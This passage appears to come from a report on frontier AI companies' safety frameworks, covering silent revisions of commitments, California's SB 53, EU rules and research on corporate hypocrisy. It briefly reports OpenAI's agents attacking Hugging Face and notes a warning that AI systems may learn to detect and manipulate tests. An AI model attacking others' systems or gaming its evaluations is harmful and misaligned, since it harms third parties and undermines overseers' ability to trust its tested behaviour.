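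The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

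Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that says only that it "may" pause cannot break its word by continuing, so it may appear to keep its promises better than a company that promised more. Cautious wording can also understate what a company does. None of the twelve frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, yet Anthropic has since given METR much of that freedom.

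xAI's revision shows how a few words can turn a promise into an option. In February 2025, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may also provide" vetted outside testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. In February it had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, and in August it said that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of its scores as a result.

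Google DeepMind made similar changes that September. It had said it would update its arguments for a model's safety as it learned more about attacks and dangers, but in the new version it said the arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues accept that a company might loosen its public wording after learning that a commitment was badly designed, or while strengthening its internal procedures. But they say outsiders cannot easily distinguish such changes from a retreat unless the company explains them.

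According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified levels of danger. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". A promise to pause is prominent enough for journalists to notice when it disappears, but most commitments in a long policy are much less conspicuous.

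### Measuring silent revision

A *silent revision* is a material change to a commitment that the company does not identify in its own account of what it revised. In September 2026, Zhu published the first systematic measurement of such changes. Zhu collected every available version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next across twelve pairs.

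A change to a commitment counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "aim to", or "aim to" with "may", is material, but rewording a promise without changing its force is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because the company had guaranteed that item. A company can drop items that follow "for example" without making a material change, because they only illustrate a rule.

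Zhu then counted the change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partially announced if the account named the subject but not the direction or substance, and silent otherwise.

For a revision with *M* material changes, of which the company partially announces *P* and leaves *S* silent, there are two rates:

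- Strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- Lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

Suppose the imaginary developer revises its policy as follows.

| Old promise | New promise | Direction | The developer's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model before release | Test every major model before release | Weakened | "We now test only major models" | Announced |
| Protect all servers holding weights | Aim to protect all servers holding weights | Weakened | "We revised the section on weight security" | Partially announced |
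| Have an outside audit every year | None | Removed | Nothing | Silent |
| Publish test results within 30 days | Publish them within 14 days | Strengthened | "We will publish results sooner" | Announced |
| None | Run a hotline for staff concerns | Added | "We are adding a staff hotline" | Announced |

The revision contains five material changes. The strict rate is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 / 5, or 20%. Three of the four changes to existing promises weaken or remove the promise.

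The rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the same text into commitments. If the audit promise counted as three commitments, because it covered the security plan, the servers and the staff, the company would have made seven material changes, three of them silent. The strict rate would then rise to 57% and the lenient rate to 43%.

### What Zhu found

Companies had published some account of their changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Under the lenient formula, 118 of these (30%) were silent. Another 134, about a third of all changes, were partially announced, meaning the company indicated where the change was without describing it. The strict formula counts these as silent too, which brings the total to 252 (64%).

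| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
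| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the overall rates leave out the company that told readers least. If all 88 of its changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. On the other hand, the rates also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu treats the silent rate for these as zero.

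Some of the partial announcements were misleadingly bland. Microsoft said it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it moved from reviewing it every six months to every twelve. Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but in one of them it had replaced a specific example, AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, leaving only an optional provision on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. By contrast, Meta stated plainly that it had changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. This made the two versions easier to compare, though the new commitment was much weaker.

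Meta had been less open a year earlier. In March 2025, it replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced existing ones, but the new text covered only those that exceeded them.

Anthropic's long account of version 3.0 explained the company's main decision well but left readers to find many of the smaller changes themselves. It ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company had loosened its promises, and Stelling and colleagues praised that openness. Yet Zhu found that 58 of the 86 changes were silent under the strict formula, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

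Changelogs with separate items had a strict rate of 61%, compared with 70% for accounts in continuous prose. With only eight revisions, that difference could easily be chance. Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight as prose, and 13% of them produced a gap at least as large. Companies that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, but the sample is too small to measure that relationship precisely.

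A redline worked better in the one case that Zhu traced in full. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the redline marked all five material changes. With only the changelog and version history, two of them would have counted as silent under the strict formula. The redline did not show the direction of those two changes, so readers still had to work out what each edit meant.

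### Why weakened promises are harder to spot

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or to a list of recommendations. This does not mean that the frameworks became weaker overall, because companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, slightly under half of all material changes were for the worse. Meta alone added 57, which helps explain how its policy kept growing while the company loosened parts of it. These counts cannot show whether a new reporting duty makes up for a lost promise to pause.

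Zhu also counted mixed changes, which made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, as weakenings. OpenAI's restatement of its computing pledge would be a mixed change by this definition, because it increased the amount but broadened the purpose. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings only slightly, from 75% to 70%.

Companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. Under the strict formula, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were also more often silent in seven of the eight revisions with an account. Under the lenient formula the difference almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies were therefore about equally likely to mention the subject of a change whether they had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but more likely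 to leave out the direction when they had weakened it.

This pattern could arise without any plan to mislead. Zhu considers structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. In a large organisation, specialists each see only part of what is happening, so a changelog might omit whatever its writers had not noticed. That would explain gaps, but not why companies were vaguer about changes that weakened their commitments. Organisations may also tend to display what reflects well on them, and the people who write changelogs may be proud of the new measures they worked on. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and a high silent revision rate is not evidence of deliberate concealment.

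The difference between 70% and 52% is also less certain than it looks. A standard test gives about a 2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but it treats every change as independent, even though changes within one revision share the same authors and changelog. OpenAI's revision also contained only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four. The pattern recurs across companies, which is better evidence than the 2% figure.

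### How far to trust the figures

The most serious weakness is that no second person coded the changes independently. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first coding under rules Zhu had written. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, plus 45 of the rest, and changed only one of those 45. Three fresh runs of the model differed from at least one of Zhu's codes on 249 entries, so Zhu re-examined all 249, and new copies of the model recoded them without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a separate sample of 50.

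The models agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced the change, partially announced it or said nothing. On that question, the two additional models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale's inventor considers 0.667 enough for tentative conclusions. Models from the same family may also miss the same things, and they were judging documents by their own developer and its competitors. Zhu has published the data and the instructions, so others can repeat the work.

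These disagreements affect the lenient rate far more than the strict one. After Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The finding that companies clearly identify only about a third of their changes is therefore fairly stable. The claim that they leave 30% completely unmentioned depends much more on how generously a reader interprets a vague sentence.

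Zhu also had nothing to compare the rates with, and banks or drug companies may leave just as many changes unannounced when they revise their policies. The rates describe individual commitments, but many readers want to know only which parts of a policy have changed. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

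A developer may change its written commitments without changing what it does. xAI may still invite outsiders to test its safeguards, and Microsoft may still review its framework twice a year. Staff may also fail to follow commitments that have not changed. But a revision changes what a later auditor will count as a breach. If the imaginary developer keeps eight of its ten promises and then deletes the other two, its record improves from 80% to 100% though its conduct has not changed. Anyone who scores a company therefore needs to say which version they used and judge past conduct by the version in force at the time.

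The embedded evaluators at OpenAI may provide some of the missing evidence about what developers do in practice. Apollo Research plans to publish two reports from its pilot, including one on how OpenAI evaluates its models and uses them internally. Mowshowitz reported that Apollo is allowed to publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose the refusal.

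## When the law treats a safety statement as a promise

Until 2026, a developer that broke a safety promise or deleted it from its policy mostly risked bad publicity. SB 53, a disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed, took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets California fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework.

### California's SB 53

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 contains the law's main duties. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. Each company chooses its own standards, including the thresholds and the level of protection, and the state can then hold the company to them.

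Suppose the imaginary developer writes in its framework that every server holding its model weights can resist attacks by criminal groups, but a fifth of the servers cannot. The developer is then failing to comply with its framework. It has probably also broken a separate ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about compliance.

That ban also applies outside the framework. It covers anything a frontier developer of any size tells people about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so a statement in an interview or blog post could break the law. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A press officer who claims full protection without asking anyone may be sincere, but the claim isn't reasonable. The exemption covers only statements, so if a competent auditor had wrongly assured the developer that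 every server was protected, the developer's claim might be excusable, but the gap in protection would still breach the framework.

Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, the penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, though the total penalty would depend on how many violations a court counted. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception late in the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

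A company may still weaken its framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public version could be out of date for up to a month. But a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal, unless Google could show that it had released the model mainly for testing.

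In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and said OpenAI seemed to have released it without them. OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in the safety report released with the model that it required the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

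Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. The sections of California's law on frameworks and penalties contain no such rule. If a company can decide what an unclear promise means on the day it releases the model, the promise hardly restrains the company.

The law also did not cover the most alarming incident of its first year. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The legislature had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which may help explain why the attack was not covered. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. He can also use older laws.

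### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, and the attorney general will be able to sue over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

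Congress could override both laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US government wants a federal law to replace the patchwork of state rules. It also found that states had passed modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Williams and Freund point out that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on company frameworks. A company that wrote a weak framework before these laws existed may therefore have little to change.

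In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe harm on a large scale. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories agree to maintain and implement a safety framework. Zhu explains that they must also reassess it at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, though neither this rule nor California's requires companies to list every altered commitment.

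Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The fines are for breaches of the Act itself, so a company that departs from the code can still argue that it met the Act's requirements another way.

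For some parts of a framework, the code requires only a "high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures", as quoted in METR's (2025) template for developers. The public may see even less than that. For EU purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is only the public summary of a fuller document, so European officials may be able to hold OpenAI to promises in that document that its customers cannot read.

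### Deception and puffery

American law restricted misleading safety claims before any state regulated AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

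The FTC has often applied this rule to privacy promises. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, but rented it to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. Gateway settled charges that breaking the promise was deceptive and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had supplied under the old one.

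One critic of Anthropic's RSP drew a comparison with a website that changes its privacy policy, as Gateway did. But Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old promise. It would be much harder to show that people subscribed to a chatbot because its developer had promised to pause training if the risks grew too high. A promise about how a chatbot talks to children fits the comparison better, because parents may rely on it when deciding whether to let their children use the product.

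State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that a group of attorneys general believed OpenAI's actions in a security breach may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. These laws can apply even when an incident falls outside SB 53.

Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Courts usually dismiss complaints about *puffery*, meaning statements too vague or promotional for any sensible person to rely on. Two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York show the difference.

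JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, told investors before its 2010 share offering that it had pollution-control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that it had left out serious pollution problems at one of its plants. In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the court let their claim proceed. The judges thought the company's detailed description could reassure investors that it was taking reasonably effective steps to control pollution, even though it had not promised that its equipment would always work.

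Cigna, a health insurer, praised integrity in its code of ethics and told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. Regulators later found serious failures in its Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new customers in the affected plans. Investors sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on.

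If the imaginary developer told investors "We have installed protection that can resist criminal groups" without mentioning the unprotected servers, it would be in a similar position to JinkoSolar. If it claimed only to be "committed to industry-leading security", it could probably defend itself as Cigna did.

### Why precise promises carry more risk

The next table shows how the developer's legal risk changes with the wording of its statement. In each case, 80% of the developer's servers have the protection, and the statement appears in its California framework.

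| What the developer writes | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| "Every server holding our weights can resist criminal groups." | It has broken its framework and made a false statement, and investors could sue |
| "We will protect every server by 30 June." | It breaks its framework if it misses the deadline, but the statement was not false if it had a sound plan when it wrote it |
| "We apply appropriate protection to our weights." | A breach is very hard to prove, and a court would probably call the statement puffery |
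| "We may add protection where we consider it necessary." | It has promised nothing that it could break |

A cautious lawyer would prefer the last sentence in the table, although it is the least useful to a reader.

Companies were already using vague wording before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues had by then scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Liability gives companies another reason to keep such wording, and to soften clearer promises when they next revise them.

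OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet what it called "baseline legal requirements". In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. It gives no overall figure for acceptable risk, so an attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise. Other statements are more precise. For example, OpenAI says it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, which an inspector could check.

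In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. But OpenAI names the new document as its framework under California law. The passage that the Midas Project relied on is in the Preparedness Framework, so the legal duty to comply may no longer cover it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wrote the new document for this purpose, and the start of EU enforcement that August gave it another reason to write one.

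The incentive to be vague has limits. California's fines are small for the largest developers, and a company that says nothing definite about its security may lose customers who need assurance. Investor lawsuits can cost far more than $1 million, so they probably influence wording more than the fines do, especially at a company like Anthropic that is preparing to go public.

Liability could also discourage companies from warning about danger. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate it or play it down. Its good-faith exception should protect an executive who gives a reasonable warning that turns out to be wrong. But a company's lawyers may still prefer silence, because it carries less legal risk than a frank estimate.

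### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic also has separate legal and voluntary documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The RSP remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

Anthropic's RSP uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's legal definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet the legal definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

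Anthropic's summary of the FCF also lists hacking, as well as the nuclear and radiological weapons that the RSP no longer covers. Someone who read only the RSP might think Anthropic had stopped assessing those weapons.

Readers can tell more easily which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic can also set itself difficult goals in the RSP without risking a fine each time it misses one. In the FCF, it promises the justification that California requires and also a changelog, which the law does not require.

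But readers now have to trace commitments from one document to the other. Until February, Anthropic promised in the RSP to develop plans for security audits that included independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based tests of whether controls worked, and test attacks by renowned outside experts. Zhu found the closest surviving commitment in the July version of the FCF, where Anthropic says that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The state can enforce that sentence, but it is much less specific than the old promise. When Anthropic explained the RSP revision, it did not tell readers where to find the remaining commitment.

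The two documents can also differ when Anthropic updates one before the other. Anthropic changed the RSP's threshold for automated AI research on 2 April 2026, but did not revise the corresponding threshold in the FCF until 8 June. For those 67 days, the state could hold the company to a threshold that its voluntary policy no longer used. When Anthropic changed the RSP threshold again in July, it updated the FCF 16 days later.

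Readers also can't easily check what Anthropic changed in the FCF. Its changelog lists four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. Outsiders have to trust the company's description of changes to its legally enforceable promises, although they can compare every version of the voluntary policy.

The RSP still has some legal force. If Anthropic used it to misrepresent its current safeguards, the company could violate California's ban on misleading statements. A promise that Anthropic meant to keep but later broke is different, because it was not false when made. California requires a company to comply with its "frontier AI framework", which Anthropic has said is the FCF. On that reading, the state would not require Anthropic to follow the RSP or justify changes to it, though a court might treat the two documents as a single framework.

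Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon transparency practices as their models became more capable or competition increased. That protection is much weaker for promises a company makes only in a voluntary policy.

### A stricter rule for environmental promises

In the EU, a company that makes a vague promise about its future environmental performance is in a weaker legal position than one that makes a precise promise. Directive 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, amends the EU's consumer protection rules. Suppose an airline advertises that it will be climate neutral by 2040. The claim is misleading if it is likely to influence customers' decisions and the airline does not have:

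- clear, objective commitments that the public can see and verify;
- a detailed and realistic plan, with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to carry it out;
- regular checks by an independent expert, whose findings are available to consumers.

An American company may escape liability because its promise was too vague to rely on, but under the directive that vagueness would count against it. The airline can still aim for climate neutrality, but it cannot use that aim to attract customers unless it has done the work to support it.

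The directive does not cover AI safety, but a similar rule for claims about an AI product's future safety would work for some aims. The imaginary developer could promise to protect its remaining servers by 30 June, publish a budget and pay an auditor to report each quarter how many are still unprotected. It would have to keep the servers' locations secret, but customers could follow the total.

Anthropic's Roadmap also sets a measurable goal, which is for its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. To meet the rule, Anthropic would have to make this goal a firm commitment and have someone else check the result. According to Williams and Freund, a third party already reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments, so Anthropic could extend that review to the goal.

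OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team met part of the standard because it had a deadline and a stated share. To meet the rest, OpenAI would have needed a yearly schedule and an independent expert to check it. The expert's first report could have shown how much computing power the team was getting before journalists found out.

Some safety aims could not be made into promises. A developer could not promise to keep its weights safe from the most capable governments, because no plan for doing so would be realistic yet. It could advertise a funded research programme and let experts check the work, provided it did not promise success. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, could not be a promise either, because it has no deadline or agreed measure.

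A promise that much more capable AI will remain under human control would fail because tests might not show how a future model would behave, even if an expert could confirm that the company had spent the money and run them. Anthropic warns in the RSP that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A promise to make the whole industry safe would also fail, because no company can carry out a plan that depends on its rivals' cooperation.

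The rule would therefore exclude many of the aims that matter most. Companies might respond by keeping quiet about these aims, as some businesses already do about their environmental goals (a practice known as greenhushing). Lawmakers could reduce this risk by applying the rule only to claims that help sell a product. A developer could then still tell a legislature that it hopes to solve a problem and does not yet know how. Because the environmental rule has applied only since September, it is too early to tell whether it leads companies to plan better or to say less.

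## How audiences react when words exceed deeds

A rule against unsupported promises could lead companies to stop announcing aims they cannot yet meet. The public's loss would depend on whether such announcements ever improve a company's conduct and whether anyone penalizes the company for falling short. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from companies' environmental and social promises and from experiments about individual hypocrites.

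### Two views of unmet aims

*Aspirational talk* is an organisation's public statement of aims it does not yet live up to. One school of organisation research holds that such talk often takes the place of action. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations keep their formal structure separate from the informal way their staff work. Nils Brunsson later argued that hypocrisy is a normal way to handle people who want incompatible things, because an organisation can satisfy some with words and others with actions. In 2001, BP endorsed sustainability when it explained its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, but its wording let it keep its focus on fossil fuels.

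Brunsson also thought that talking about a problem makes action on it less likely. If a company sets up a council for gender equality, everyone assumes that someone is dealing with the issue, so managers can put off acting. Similarly, if the imaginary developer set up a board committee on weight security, lawmakers might stop asking about its servers, and the fifth that are unprotected could stay that way for longer.

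*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) examines corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning a company's social and environmental efforts. It argues that a gap between words and action can stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully closes it. An announced aim gives staff, customers and campaigners a standard to hold the company to.

A later paper, *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020), criticises Brunsson for looking mainly at the short term. It cites research on Shell, whose idealised statements about sustainable development drew the company into talks with its critics and eventually led it to revise some of its practices. At the hearing-aid company Oticon, employees had to explain a new organisational structure to journalists, which helped make it real. These case studies show that words can lead to action, but not how often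 they do. Shell is also an awkward example, because the same paper lists its net-zero ideal among the lofty statements that seem inconsistent with a company's business.

*Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does by saying something and the effect the words have on others. A company that announces a recycling policy has already done something by announcing it, but what happens next depends on how its audiences understand the announcement and whether they act on it.

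*Timely Hypocrisy?* describes four ways in which companies handle gaps between their words and deeds, and what it would take for each to lead to better conduct. It predicts that aspirational talk will fail when nobody demands follow-up, or when a company is always moving towards a goal but never reaches it. Hershey, Mars and Nestlé have all said they support ending child slavery, yet studies and documentary films show that cheap cocoa from West Africa still depends on child labour. The paper's examples do not include AI companies, but its categories fit several of their actions.

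| What a company does | A similar case in AI | What could lead to improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration: it describes aims it does not yet meet | Anthropic's goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap | Audiences take the aims seriously and demand action |
| Deferment: it delays but says the aim still stands | Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when it had not published a model card | The company gives public reasons, and others press it for a new timetable |
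| Evasion: it distances itself from past conduct | Meta called its chatbot rules "erroneous" after Reuters asked about them | Critics keep up the pressure without treating the past as the whole story |
| Re-narration: it retells its past selectively | OpenAI said its computing pledge had always covered safety work across the company | Regulators and others hold the company to its own words |

All four remedies require someone outside the company to know what it is doing. Film-makers cannot inspect a developer's servers the way they can visit a cocoa farm, so pressure on AI companies has to come largely from staff, auditors and embedded evaluators.

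Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic partly supports both sides. He credits a published standard with the company's progress against jailbreaks, but thinks the near-impossible targets motivated people least. If he is right, staff are more likely to change their conduct to meet an aim they think they can reach, but this is one insider's view of one company.

### Why people condemn hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. By condemning bad behaviour, hypocrites lead others to believe that they behave well themselves. Other possible reasons for the dislike are that hypocrites are inconsistent, lack self-control or knowingly do wrong.

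The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested the idea in its title. In the first, 619 people read stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour did more for a character's reputation than saying outright that they did not do it. In the third, people thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of someone who did so after simply denying it.

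The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. The fifth study showed that the confession has to be about the condemned behaviour, because admitting to an unrelated but equally serious wrong earned no forgiveness.

Outsiders usually know little about how well an AI developer protects its own models, much like the participants in the first study who had no information about conduct. A developer that criticises careless rivals may therefore gain trust it does not deserve. If the later studies also apply to AI developers, the imaginary developer would limit the damage by saying that every company should protect all its servers and that it has so far protected 80% of its own. It would gain nothing by confessing to a late safety report instead.

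However, the participants judged characters in short stories, and most of the offences were private and fairly minor. People might be much less forgiving of a company whose admitted weakness could let someone steal a dangerous model.

Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, conclude from the research that people sometimes judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers, but not always. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies with 962 participants, who blamed people more for the same environmental damage if those people had spoken up for climate protection than if they had said nothing. The difference was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. A developer's allies may likewise be more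 forgiving of a lapse than its opponents are, though several critics of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite shared the company's concerns about AI.

The order in which people learn of a company's words and deeds also matters. In an experiment on corporate responsibility, a company seemed more hypocritical when its statement came before the conduct that contradicted it than when it came after. Perhaps a later statement sounds like a resolution to do better. Meta was in the worse position when its chatbot rules leaked, because it had already promised careful safeguards. It announced its parental controls only after the leak.

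A company that cared only about its image might decide to promise nothing until a scandal breaks. That would defeat the purpose of an if-then commitment, which has to be in place before the dangerous model exists.

*Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, distinguishes companies that look hypocritical because of deceptive practices from those that look hypocritical because of mere inconsistency. OpenAI's secret exit agreements fit the first category, and Google's late model card fits the second. The public may still react harshly to inconsistency. In a separate set of six experiments, people punished companies both for poor results and for actions that suggested bad motives, and firms with more credibility suffered more. On that evidence, Anthropic's reputation for safety would make its own lapses more damaging.

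### Admitting a failure and lowering the standard

Admitting to a flexible standard can also backfire. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. In the main comparison, two speakers told equivalent lies, one after saying that lying is never okay and the other after saying it is sometimes okay. Participants tended to judge the second speaker more harshly, even though that speaker's words matched their conduct and very few people believe that lying is never okay.

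In the first five studies, the gap in moral ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random person rating the absolute speaker would give a higher score than a random person rating the flexible speaker about 60% of the time at the low end of that range and 69% at the high end. The effect is moderate, and many people would still prefer the flexible speaker.

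Participants took an absolute statement against lying as a sign that the speaker would be honest in future, even after seeing the speaker lie. They judged speakers who took a flexible stance more harshly than those who took no position. US government officials expected a flexible stance to hurt the speaker, which may help explain why public figures so rarely take one.

This result can be reconciled with the finding on honest hypocrites because the two kinds of speaker admit different things. An honest hypocrite upholds the standard and admits to breaking it, while a flexible speaker says that breaking it is sometimes acceptable. The imaginary developer would be an honest hypocrite if it said, "All our servers need this protection, and a fifth of them still lack it." If it said instead that some servers do not need the protection, it would be taking a flexible stance, and people might trust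 it less even if the claim were true.

Anthropic now admits that it may not meet all its own recommendations for the industry, as an honest hypocrite would. It has also made its promise to pause conditional. Huppert and colleagues' results suggest that this second change could reduce trust in the company, even if the new policy describes its likely behaviour more accurately.

Other developers would then have a reason to make absolute promises they do not expect to keep. SB 53 gives their lawyers a reason to avoid such promises, so a developer may make absolute promises in interviews and more cautious ones in its legal documents.

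The experiments may exaggerate how much flexibility would harm a company. Participants judged individuals on a simple moral question, whereas a safety engineer reading a technical policy may value a well-explained exception. Huppert and colleagues also accept that hypocrisy may do more harm than flexibility in some situations.

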